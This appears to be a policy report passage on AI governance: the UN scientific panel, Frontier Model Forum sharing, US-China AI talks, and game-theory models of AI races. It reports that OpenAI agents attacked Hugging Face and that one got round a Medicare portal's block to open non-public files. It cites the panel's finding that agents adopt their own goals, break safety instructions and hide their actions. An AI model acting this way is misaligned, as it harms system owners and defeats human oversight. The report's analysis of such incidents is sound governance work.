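The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is newer and has a mandate from nearly every government. The General Assembly established it in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. The panel covers only non-military AI. UN staff support the panel but do not direct its scientific work, and the UN does not review or approve its findings, according to the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026).

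The panel's members come from 37 countries. The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026) reported that Maria Ressa, who chairs the panel with Bengio, said the panel required broad scientific consensus before including a finding in its first report. This requirement makes the findings harder to dismiss, but it could also exclude dangers that only a few researchers have noticed.

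The panel's first thematic brief examined the attack on Hugging Face. It came out on 21 September 2026, about two months after the company disclosed the attack, which was much quicker than an annual report. The panel defined loss of control as people no longer being able to count on steering, limiting or shutting down an AI system that acts by itself. Bengio said researchers had long warned that three conditions could lead to it, and that all three had now come together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. One lesson was that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. The panel was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do, problems that better network security would not fix.

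The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* notes that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern, which is a strong argument for sharing reports internationally. The panel relied on disclosures from OpenAI, Hugging Face and METR, along with wider research, and such a panel can't study accidents that nobody reports. It offered practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options rather than recommendations.

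McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, disputes the panel's claim to be non-political. He argues that deciding what counts as a risk or an opportunity is a political judgment, and that the panel, in its first report, warned about concentrated power while promoting a spread of AI that would rely on the same few companies. This criticism applies better to the panel's advice on economic development than to its reconstruction of a hacking incident. Separately, Bengio chairs one panel and co-chairs the other, so agreement between them is weaker confirmation than it might seem.

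### Sharing information among rivals

Companies have a channel of their own. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025, all the members signed a voluntary agreement that covers three kinds of information, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*:

- Vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards
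- Threats, such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model
- Capabilities of concern, such as help with biological weapons or the ability to act autonomously

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, from February 2026, reports that members have shared all three kinds of information, including collections of jailbreaks. The Forum also used the agreement to prepare guidance on requests that have both legitimate and dangerous uses, and it planned to pilot sharing with companies outside the Forum. It did not say how often members had shared anything, or describe a case in which a warning from one company prevented harm at another. The agreement is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether it requires members to disclose serious flaws.

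In the clearest public example, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have used the Forum to detect attempts to train imitation models on their models' answers, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while Anthropic, Google and the Forum declined to comment. OpenAI had accused the Chinese company DeepSeek, in a memo to Congress, of trying to "free-ride" on the work of American laboratories.

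One reason for this is safety. Meserole told Congress that the copy can acquire the original's capabilities without its safeguards. But American officials also reportedly estimate that unauthorised copying costs the companies billions of dollars a year in profit. Sharing information that protects everybody's sales is relatively easy, but it is less clear whether a member would share a discovery that helped a rival or made its own product look unsafe.

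Competition law complicates sharing too. Meserole, who directs the Forum, asked for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law. He also wanted policymakers to strengthen existing channels, including those between developers and CAISI, rather than create new ones.

Three of the Forum's members, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, nevertheless plan to launch a separate safety standards organisation without government oversight by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

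The Partnership on AI is an earlier organization with a wider membership. Large American technology companies founded it in 2016, and universities and civil society groups joined them. It has published guidance on releasing models and on AI-made media, and it launched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. It has no power over its members. The digital rights group Access Now resigned in 2020, saying it had not found that the partnership changed the companies' attitudes.

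### The Medicare portal

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes sharing information from reporting an incident. It says incident reports usually go from a company to an authority within a defined period. The company has to tell a regulator about something it might prefer to keep private.

An Australian case shows what happens without such a system. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine requested information from a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. When the portal blocked the request, the agent got round the restriction and opened non-public files, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI said the files contained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that it had found no evidence of access to patient records. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the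 impact "relatively minor".

According to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*, OpenAI learned of the access in August and notified the government on 10 September by emailing a general Services Australia inbox. OpenAI discovered the access through a review it began after the attack on Hugging Face. Services Australia later passed the email to the government's cybersecurity centre. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the case public on 23 September and said he was deeply disappointed by the delay.

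Australia therefore waited 84 days to hear about the intrusion. For at least the first six weeks, OpenAI did not know about it either. The company then took 10 to 40 days to notify Australia, depending on when in August it found out. A rule requiring notice within three days of discovery would have removed most of this second delay but would not have shortened the first. To shorten the first, OpenAI would have to check its agents' activity sooner, or the portal's operators would have to notice an intruder. Albanese said the investigation would also examine why government systems had missed the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) also reports delays within the government.

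No arrangement described so far appears to have required OpenAI to tell Australia earlier. Australia belongs to the network of institutes, but the network develops tests and does not receive accident reports from companies. CAISI's agreements are between companies and the American government. The Forum's agreement covers sharing information among its members. OpenAI had promised the White House that it would share information about risks with governments, but the promise set no deadline for reporting incidents. The Paris Call came two months too late, and its signatories agreed only to explore an alert mechanism. The incident channel that the United States and China announced in September would not have helped Australia.

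The closest laws were a poor fit. California requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovery, but it mostly reserves that term for cases involving death, injury or catastrophic risk, and the report goes to a Californian office. The EU code of practice sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents to European authorities. Australia's data breach rules make the organisation that holds personal information responsible for reporting, and this portal held aggregate figures. Giving that organisation the duty makes sense when the intruder is a criminal, who won't report the breach. An AI company whose agent breaks in by accident can report it, so the same duty could reasonably fall on the company.

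Part of the problem would be easy to fix. Each government could publish an address for AI incidents that someone monitors around the clock, and developers could promise to report incidents to it within a fixed number of days. Neither step would require agreement on how powerful models should become. After the case, Australia set up a taskforce to review how it handles such incidents.

### Why this work is easier, and what it can replace

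Countries cooperate on testing methods because the work takes few resources and everyone can use the result. Singapore, Japan and Britain spent some staff time and computing power leading the language exercise. Kenya learned how to test models better without making Japan's tests any worse. Knowing how to grade an answer in Kiswahili doesn't help a rival build a stronger model, so participants gave up almost no strategic advantage. By contrast, limiting development reduces companies' sales, and the country with the most advanced models loses the most.

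Incident reporting falls between the two. A company that reports an incident faces embarrassment and perhaps legal trouble, while much of the benefit goes to others who can fix the same weakness. This smaller version of the free-riding problem may explain why companies have been more willing to exchange jailbreaks in private than to accept deadlines for reporting their own accidents. But governments sometimes decline to cooperate even when it would require almost nothing of them. The United States, for example, declined to nominate anyone to advise on the International AI Safety Report.

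The main objection to this cooperation is that governments can use it as a substitute for harder commitments. A minister can point to a joint test as progress on safety without saying what result would stop a release. There is some evidence for this concern. Governments promised in Seoul to propose risk thresholds and then dropped the idea, while their institutes went on improving ways to measure risk. The White House also favours sharing best practices but not a global regulator, so support for shared methods need not lead to support for limits.

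But abandoning the tests would not make governments more willing to set limits, and it would make any limits they did set harder to apply. A threshold is of little use if two competent institutes can test the same model and disagree about whether the model has crossed it. The objection applies better to governments that fund the tests but never say in advance which results would make them act.

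## Talks between the United States and China

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to American restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. That November, President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. They probably found this easy to promise, since neither had much reason to want a machine to make that decision.

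Presidents Trump and Xi have gone further on paper. They met three times in 2026, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen, while their governments fought over chips.

### Beijing and Washington

Trump and Xi discussed AI regulation in Beijing in May and agreed to start talks on it, according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). In its account of the summit, which was mostly about trade, the White House also claimed that the leaders had agreed that Iran must not have a nuclear weapon and that North Korea should give up its own. Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026) notes that Chinese statements affirmed neither claim, which is a reason for caution about anything only one side has announced.

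Each side could tell its public that it entered the talks from a position of strength. Trump says the United States is far ahead in AI. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted talks because it feared losing that lead, after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July.

*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the first round of talks under Trump took place in September, while he was publicly rejecting guardrails. After Xi visited Washington later that month, the two governments published almost identical texts, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). They agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up an incident channel, a line for warning each other of a serious AI accident or attack. They also agreed to speed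 up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

The White House wrote "SI" throughout, short for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and claimed that the leaders had agreed to use this term. China's text kept "AI", though its foreign ministry said that it "respects" Trump's choice and "attaches importance" to it, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). This difference is trivial. The overlap matters more because both governments put the channel in writing, so either can complain if the other fails to set it up.

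### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

The third meeting took place on 19 November alongside a summit of APEC, a forum of Pacific economies. It lasted about an hour, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Xinhua published China's account the same day in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). In it, Xi says that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and make sure that AI "always remains under human control". The account doesn't record Trump's answer to this proposal.

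The Americans made larger claims in spoken remarks a day later. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. Trump told reporters that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails", but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
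|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons in Iran and North Korea (May) | Agreed, in writing | Not affirmed |
| Regular dialogue on AI (September) | Agreed, in writing | Agreed, in writing |
| Incident channel (September) | Agreed, in writing | Agreed, in writing |
| Humans in major military decisions (November) | Agreed, according to Bessent on television | No mention |
| Joint guardrails (November) | Agreed, according to Trump at a briefing | No mention |

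China's account therefore does not confirm Bessent's claim, but it does not contradict it either, since keeping AI under human control could include weapons. For now, the claim rests mainly on what one official said in an interview, and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. If Bessent is right, the agreement goes well beyond the nuclear understanding of 2024 and might be the most important result of the year's talks.

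Bessent also gave two descriptions of the agreement that differ in meaning. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". In the same interview he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". If a general ordered an attack and a swarm of drones then chose its own targets, the second statement would permit this because a human launched the operation, but the first would forbid it because the drones would be making military decisions with no human involved.

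Even the stricter version leaves open how much a human has to do. An officer who approves 200 targets in a minute is involved, but has hardly checked them. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI to help it decide faster than its adversaries. He thinks commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends if there are no clear limits on which decisions belong to humans. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it.

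### The incident channel is not working yet

The channel was not yet operational in mid-November, about seven weeks after the governments announced it, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA (2026). Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, had discussed an emergency mechanism in September. Since then, the two sides had relied largely on direct contact between senior officials.

Bessent had said the two countries would use the Shenzhen summit to work out how to warn each other about safety problems. He also hoped they would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, which would have been real progress because China is outside the network of institutes that already shares such methods. Xinhua's account of the leaders' meeting mentions neither, and no public report up to early December shows that the channel has begun to work.

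This delay is hard to attribute to the difficulty of arms control, because a warning line does not limit what either country may build and can be set up without inspecting data centres. However, the governments do have to settle some practical questions that are harder than they look.

If an American company's AI agent broke into the computers of a Chinese electricity grid during a test, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the Chinese operator would see an intrusion coming from American addresses. It would not know whether this was an accident, a crime or the start of a war.

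The officials on duty first need to know whether the channel covers the event. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asked in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. A definition limited to accidents would be of little use here, because China would have to know that the event was an accident before it could call to ask about the cause. A better definition would be based on what the victim can see, and would cover, for example, any intrusion into critical infrastructure that seems to involve an AI agent.

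A channel between the two governments needs people to answer it, and Bessent and He are busy economic officials who won't hold their posts forever. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* quotes Trump telling Xi in Shenzhen that they would "never have a problem" while the two of them were in charge. Trump has two years left in office. A channel that outlasts him needs an office on each side that is staffed day and night, with named deputies and the authority to get an answer from a company quickly. Australia has already had problems after a warning went to a general inbox.

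The American office may not know the answer at first. OpenAI took about a week to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, and several weeks to discover the Australian intrusion. The victim may well notice an attack before the developer does, so both governments need to be able to say "we are looking into it" without the other assuming this is a lie.

The hardest part is showing that the intrusion was an accident. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, quoted by The Straits Times, the researcher Christopher LaRoche says a hotline could be a step in the right direction, but that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that it was not attacking deliberately. A denial alone would not be convincing, because a government that had attacked deliberately would also deny it.

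Washington could offer better evidence by handing over the agent's instructions and a list of every address it had used, which the Chinese operator could compare with its own records. It could also have the company shut the agent down at an agreed minute while the operator watched the intrusion stop. A spy agency could do all this too, but it would lose its access to the grid, which it would want to keep. The evidence would therefore be reasonably convincing, though not conclusive.

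However, the same records could reveal what the model can do and where its safeguards are weak. The company might refuse to release them, and American officials might not want China to have them. The governments would need to decide in advance what they would share, because neither is likely to negotiate this well during an attack on one of its electricity grids.

### Chips as an obstacle and as a lever

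Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips. Chinese companies had been renting computing power from data centres in other countries, which let them use American chips they could not buy. According to NDTV Profit's *China Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole*, the new rule requires suppliers to get a licence if they know their chips will serve these companies. Data centres that already rent to them have 90 days from the rule's effective date to get approval.

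The rule also adds licence requirements for advanced chips going to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, where American officials see a high risk that the chips will be diverted to China. It exempts some commercial recommendation systems and qualifying shipments to American-owned companies in those five countries.

China's commerce ministry replied that the rule departed from the consensus between the two presidents. It threatened countermeasures if Washington insists on "going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). China could, for example, restrict exports of rare earths, metals that electronics manufacturers need.

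Bessent is involved in both policies. He leads the American side in AI safety talks with China, and Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips* reports that the Commerce Department wrote the chip rule at the direction of his department and the National Security Council. He told CNBC that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition". He may believe that, but Chinese officials have to deal with him on both AI safety and chips.

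Chip controls do not appear to have stopped the talks so far. Xi went ahead with the meeting after the new rule and greeted Trump at the airport, which Ng says he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told Bloomberg that China needed to stop the spiral of additional controls and that Trump was its best option. *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026), from the American think tank CSIS, had similarly argued in May that Beijing was trying to prevent new tariffs and export controls.

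If so, chips may be part of the reason China keeps talking, and the United States could in principle offer to relax some controls in return for a commitment on safety, though there is no public sign that it has. This leverage may be weakening. Bessent said that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced it may buy under licence, because it was trying to build its own. He thinks Chinese chipmakers are many years behind, but a country that expects eventually to make its own chips has less reason to accept limits in exchange for American ones. The United States also loses bargaining power when it imposes controls without asking for anything in return, because it can no longer use the threat of those controls in negotiations.

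### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

In December 2025, the United States also launched Pax Silica with Japan, South Korea, Australia, Singapore and Israel. The group aims to make technology supply chains less dependent on suppliers that could use their position to apply pressure. The State Department said at the time that the group was not meant to isolate any country.

On the Sunday before the Shenzhen meeting, the department announced that those six countries, along with Britain, India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, had signed the San Francisco Declaration. The signatories promise to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology and to protect the ports, power supplies and networks the industry relies on. They also call for coordinated action against economic coercion and "non-market policies and practices", a phrase Western governments commonly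 use about China. Anews reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign soon after.

Asked about the San Francisco Declaration, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that China opposed closed and exclusive groupings in AI and that the technology should benefit all humanity. The complaint has some merit, since the declaration is about keeping technology away from countries the group does not trust. But China is building its own group, the World AI Cooperation Organization, and the declaration doesn't prevent any signatory from warning China about a dangerous accident.

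Membership does not guarantee good treatment from the United States either. Singapore signed the declaration, which includes a promise to fight smuggling, and a day later the United States included it on its list of places with a high risk of chip diversion.

### The case against global rules

Trump told the APEC summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". He called AI "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that people had to watch. His main argument concerns China. In September he said that those who wanted to slow AI down would stop American progress "because we're leading China by a lot", according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). He also said he would "rather not integrate" with China on AI, because a country in the lead should not open its work to its rival.

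This is a serious argument against a joint slowdown, because the country behind would gain time to catch up and might cheat if nobody could check what happened in its data centres. But it is a poor argument against a channel for reporting incidents, because telling China that an agent has escaped doesn't make Chinese models any better. Trump's comparison of AI fears to "hoaxes" such as global warming is weaker still after the summer's break-ins.

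Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told AFP that Trump's confidence in the American lead "gives him more leeway" to approve talks. This helps explain how Trump could reject global rules and announce guardrails with Xi in the same week. A deal between two presidents also avoids giving an international body power over American companies, which he had objected to at the UN. But his willingness to talk may depend on the lead. If Chinese models caught up, he or his successor might decide that talks had become too risky, even though two equally capable rivals would need them most.

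### Can narrow talks survive the rivalry?

Bessent thinks the United States and China can cooperate on AI safety because both would suffer from the same dangers. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need to talk regularly before anything goes badly wrong. Analysts cited by CBS News also valued the working groups from the September summit because these groups could keep disputes from escalating.

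Zhu Feng, an international relations scholar at Nanjing University, is more sceptical. He told Bloomberg that summits were unlikely to bring substantive change in relations, and that "we need not harbour excessive illusions". *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, similarly concluded after the Beijing summit that the strategic competition was unchanged and that further meetings would manage tensions rather than resolve core conflicts. Chan expects talks to continue but calls a "grand bargain" or an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

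The talks continued in 2026 through a new round of chip controls and a threat of retaliation, which supports Bessent's view that they can last. But neither government has accepted a limit that the other could check, which supports Zhu's view of what the talks have achieved. Even the warning line, which requires no such limit, was not working seven weeks after the two governments agreed to it. The habit of talking may still be useful, because Bessent could at least call He if an American AI agent got into a Chinese power grid.

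The next chance to finish the channel is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump told Fox News that Xi would attend, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). On 4 December he told reporters only that China would be represented in some way. Trade will take up some of the attention. The two sides still have to settle tariff cuts on about $30 billion worth of each other's goods, and their trade truce runs out on 10 January. But officials could agree on a definition of an incident and exchange the names of duty officers without waiting for either president.

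## Why promises without an enforcer hold or fail: what models show

Neither the United States nor China can force the other to keep a promise about AI, and rival companies are in much the same position unless a government steps in. Game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others do, can help explain when such a promise is worth keeping anyway. The payoffs in the examples below are illustrations, not estimates.

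### Two games

In the prisoner's dilemma, two developers each decide whether to race or to hold back, for example by finishing their safety tests before training a bigger model. A developer's payoff depends on both choices:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer holds back | 3 | 0 |
| Developer races | 5 | 1 |

A developer does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both developers therefore race and get 1 each, though they would get 3 each if both held back. Promising to hold back doesn't change this, because a developer that fully believed its rival's promise would still do better by racing.

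If the payoff from racing alone is 2 instead of 5, perhaps because customers avoid developers that skip their tests, the game becomes a stag hunt. The name comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, though any of them could leave to catch a hare. Holding back is now the best reply to a rival that holds back, but racing is still the best reply to one that races. With these numbers, a developer should hold back if it thinks there is more than a 50% chance that its rival will.

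The parties in a stag hunt only need reassurance, which a public pledge or a look at each other's test records might provide. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, reassurance is useless unless somebody also changes the payoffs.

Which game describes AI depends largely on how dangerous the parties think racing is. Suppose racing alone is worth 5 unless it causes a disaster, which leaves everyone with 0. If the chance of disaster is above 40%, racing alone is worth less on average than the 3 each party gets from mutual restraint, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. If a disaster is worth −20, a chance above 8% is enough. Two developers who agree about everything except the danger may therefore be playing different games. One that puts the risk at 2% will race, and its rival may race too even if it puts the risk at 20%, because holding back alone would not prevent the disaster.

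*Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the usual case for racing to artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people) as a prisoner's dilemma, and then disputes it. It argues that advocates of racing overestimate the prize and underestimate the dangers, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. The last point matters only if opponents can see what a developer does and respond, which players in a one-off prisoner's dilemma can't do.

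### Repeating the dilemma

If the same developers face the dilemma repeatedly, each can punish the other for cheating. Let the payoffs be T = 5 for cheating alone, R = 3 for joint restraint and P = 1 for joint racing. Let δ be the weight a developer gives to the next round, so that with δ = 0.9, a gain next round is worth 90% of the same gain now. Suppose a rival discovers cheating after k rounds (the detection lag) and then races forever.

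A developer that never cheats gets R in every round. Since 1 + δ + δ² + … adds up to 1/(1 − δ), this is worth R/(1 − δ) in total. A cheater gets T for the first k rounds and P in every round after that, which is worth:

[T(1 − δ^k) + Pδ^k] / (1 − δ)

Keeping the promise is at least as good when R ≥ T(1 − δ^k) + Pδ^k. Collecting the terms with δ^k gives:

δ^k ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

The numerator is what a cheater gains per round before being caught, and the denominator is how far its payoff drops afterwards. Here the fraction is 2/4, or 0.5.

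| Rounds before discovery | Lowest δ at which restraint holds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.79 |
| 6 | 0.89 |
| 12 | 0.94 |

A developer with δ = 0.9 would keep its promise even if discovery took six rounds. But suppose there is also a 20% chance after each round that the race ends, with nothing to gain afterwards. The next round then happens only 80% of the time, so its weight falls to 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If discovery takes three rounds, δ^k is 0.72³, or about 0.37, which is below 0.5, so the developer would break its promise. If discovery takes two rounds, δ^k is about 0.52, and the developer would still keep it.

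A round here means the time a developer needs to gain a worthwhile advantage, so rounds get shorter as AI progress speeds up. If the pace of progress doubles, a cheater gets twice as many rounds during a three-month inspection. Faster progress can therefore lead one side to break a promise that both were keeping, even if neither has become less patient or less honest.

Promises are also harder to keep than to make because cheating takes time to detect, as Harstad argues in *On International Cooperation* (2024), a survey of climate agreements. A country decides once whether to join but every day whether to comply, and if it cheats, the others will probably keep their word until they notice. He adds that a weaker agreement may hold when the parties are too impatient to keep the ideal one. In AI, a promise to finish certain tests before release might survive where a promise to stop training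 would not, because a party would gain less by skipping the tests.

The threat to punish a cheater forever has a problem too, because both sides would be better off forgetting the breach and starting again, as Barrett (1998) points out in *A Theory of International Cooperation*. Each side knows this in advance, so the threat isn't very credible. Barrett prefers a strategy called Getting-Even, in which the cheater has to hold back while the other side races for as many rounds as the cheating lasted. With the payoffs above, someone who cheats for one round gets 5 and then 0, instead of 3 and 3. The punisher gets 5 in each round of punishment, so it has no reason to let the cheater off. Getting-Even requires δ to be at least 0.67 when discovery takes one round, compared with 0.5 for endless punishment, but both sides could believe the threat.

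### What makes a race dangerous

If restraint fails, the danger of the race depends partly on what the competitors know about one another. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team receives a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, the chance of a disaster is 30%.

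A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. A rival's success is worth 1 − e to the team, where e is its enmity towards rivals. At e = 1, the team sees losing to a rival as being as bad as a disaster, and at e = 0 it doesn't mind who wins.

Armstrong and his co-authors solved the model for three cases: nobody knows any team's capability, each team knows only its own, and everyone knows everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 2:

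| | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity between teams makes the race more dangerous. More teams usually do too, though there are exceptions when each team knows only its own capability. Surprisingly, information also increases the danger, because teams that don't know even their own capability can't tell whether cutting corners would win them the race. When all capabilities are public, the leader sets its safety level at its lead over the second team divided by the level of enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If enmity is 1 and the lead is 0.1, the leader accepts a 90% chance of disaster, because any more caution would let its rival overtake it.

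That result relies on the strong assumption that the team with the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a version with two states. A number, m, sets how decisive a lead is. A state whose score is half a point higher wins about 62% of the time when m is 1 and more than 99% of the time when m is 10.

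Public information then makes states compete less if they learn they are far apart in capability, but makes them cut their safety sharply if they learn they are close. The added risk outweighs the benefit only when small leads are decisive and enmity is high. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public information is riskier than private information only when m is above 6, and is safer below that. However, states that don't know even their own capability are never worse off than states that know only their own.

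Their historical example of rising decisiveness is the atomic bomb. Around 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists still published important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and American spending rose steeply. The United States later went ahead with the first test even though Edward Teller had worried that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues had shown that this was improbable, and the war would explain much of the hurry anyway, so the case illustrates the idea but is only a weak test of it.

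Leading AI companies publish test scores when they release a model, which makes much of the race public, and their models are often close in performance. Whether that is dangerous depends on how much a small lead is worth. The warning from Armstrong and his co-authors would apply if the leader could use its model to build the next one and pull away for good, but it mostly wouldn't if customers switch to whichever model is best that month.

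Neither model is an argument against inspections, because both concern knowledge of a rival's capability, whereas cooperation in the repeated game depends on knowing whether the rival is keeping its promise. An inspector who confirmed only that a developer had run its tests would help competitors detect broken promises sooner without showing them how good the developer's model was. In practice, it may be hard to confirm the tests without also revealing the model's capability.

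The gap between competitors matters in other models too. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state that is behind avoids a risky technology unless it catches up, as long as the rivals are only moderately hostile or the lagging state isn't very capable. In *The IAEA Solution*, the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and in return the leader shares other discoveries. No court has to enforce the deal, because a side that cheats loses what the other provides. But when the rewards for being first are high, the deal works only for some sizes of gap. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a laboratory race in which players who had fallen behind also made more unsafe choices.

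### Five ways to change the game

The competitors can also try to change the payoffs. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), which Askell, Brundage and Hadfield wrote while working at OpenAI, identifies five factors that make cooperation between companies more likely. Each factor corresponds to a part of the prisoner's dilemma, where S is the payoff from holding back alone (0 above).

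| Factor | What it changes | A possible example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | A higher estimated chance that the rival will hold back | Reports by outside evaluators |
| Shared upside | Higher R | Customers buy more from an industry they trust |
| Low exposure | Higher S | A delay short enough that a company can catch up |
| Low advantage | Lower T | Buyers refuse models from a company that broke its word |
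| Shared downside | Lower P | An accident at one company hurts all of them |

Pledges and summits can supply trust more easily than any other factor, but trust alone can't make cooperation the better choice in a one-off dilemma. As long as T is higher than R and P is higher than S, racing gives each side a higher payoff whether the other side cooperates or races, however much they trust each other.

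Reducing the advantage from cheating can do more. In the example where the race might end and discovery takes three rounds, restraint failed because 0.37 was below the threshold of 0.5. If the payoff from being the only one to cheat were 4 instead of 5, the threshold would be (4 − 3)/(4 − 1), or 0.33, and the same developers would keep their promises without earlier inspections or more patience.

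Askell and colleagues note limits on how far this applies. They assume at least a moderate advantage in being first, which companies don't always have, since latecomers can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. They also doubt that AI development has a definite end. It may be an endless contest to stay ahead, and always having a next round would help sustain restraint in the repeated game. They treat companies as driven only by profit to examine a bad case, but warn that this assumption can be self-fulfilling. A company that expects its rivals to care only about profit will expect them to race, and may race itself.

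### Penalties for those who sign

Another way to reduce the advantage from cheating is to let developers choose whether to promise, and penalise only those who promise and then cheat. Han and co-authors studied this in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021). They start from a race, set out in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), in which each team must complete a number of steps to win a prize. At each step a team plays either SAFE, which is slower and more expensive, or UNSAFE. Teams that finish together share the prize.

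A simplified version of the model, without running costs or income along the way, shows why a rule for everyone can go wrong. Suppose the prize is 100, and safe teams need ten rounds to finish, while unsafe teams need five but may lose everything in a disaster. The model averages the payoff over the rounds, so the same prize is worth more to a team that finishes sooner.

| Chance of disaster | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival |
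|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5 | 7 | 14 |
| 60% | 5 | 4 | 8 |
| 80% | 5 | 2 | 4 |

At 60%, the teams would both do better if both were safe, but each gains by being unsafe against a safe rival. At 80%, a team with a safe rival has no reason to take the risk. At 30%, both teams do better when both are unsafe, so penalising all risk-taking would make them worse off, which Han and co-authors call over-regulation.

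Under their alternative, teams can go their own way or make a binding agreement to act safely, with penalties from the other teams or an institution for anyone who breaks it. They found that giving teams this choice led to socially beneficial results in every short-race scenario they considered. Teams can presumably stay out when risk-taking is harmless enough and sign when they want a reliable partner.

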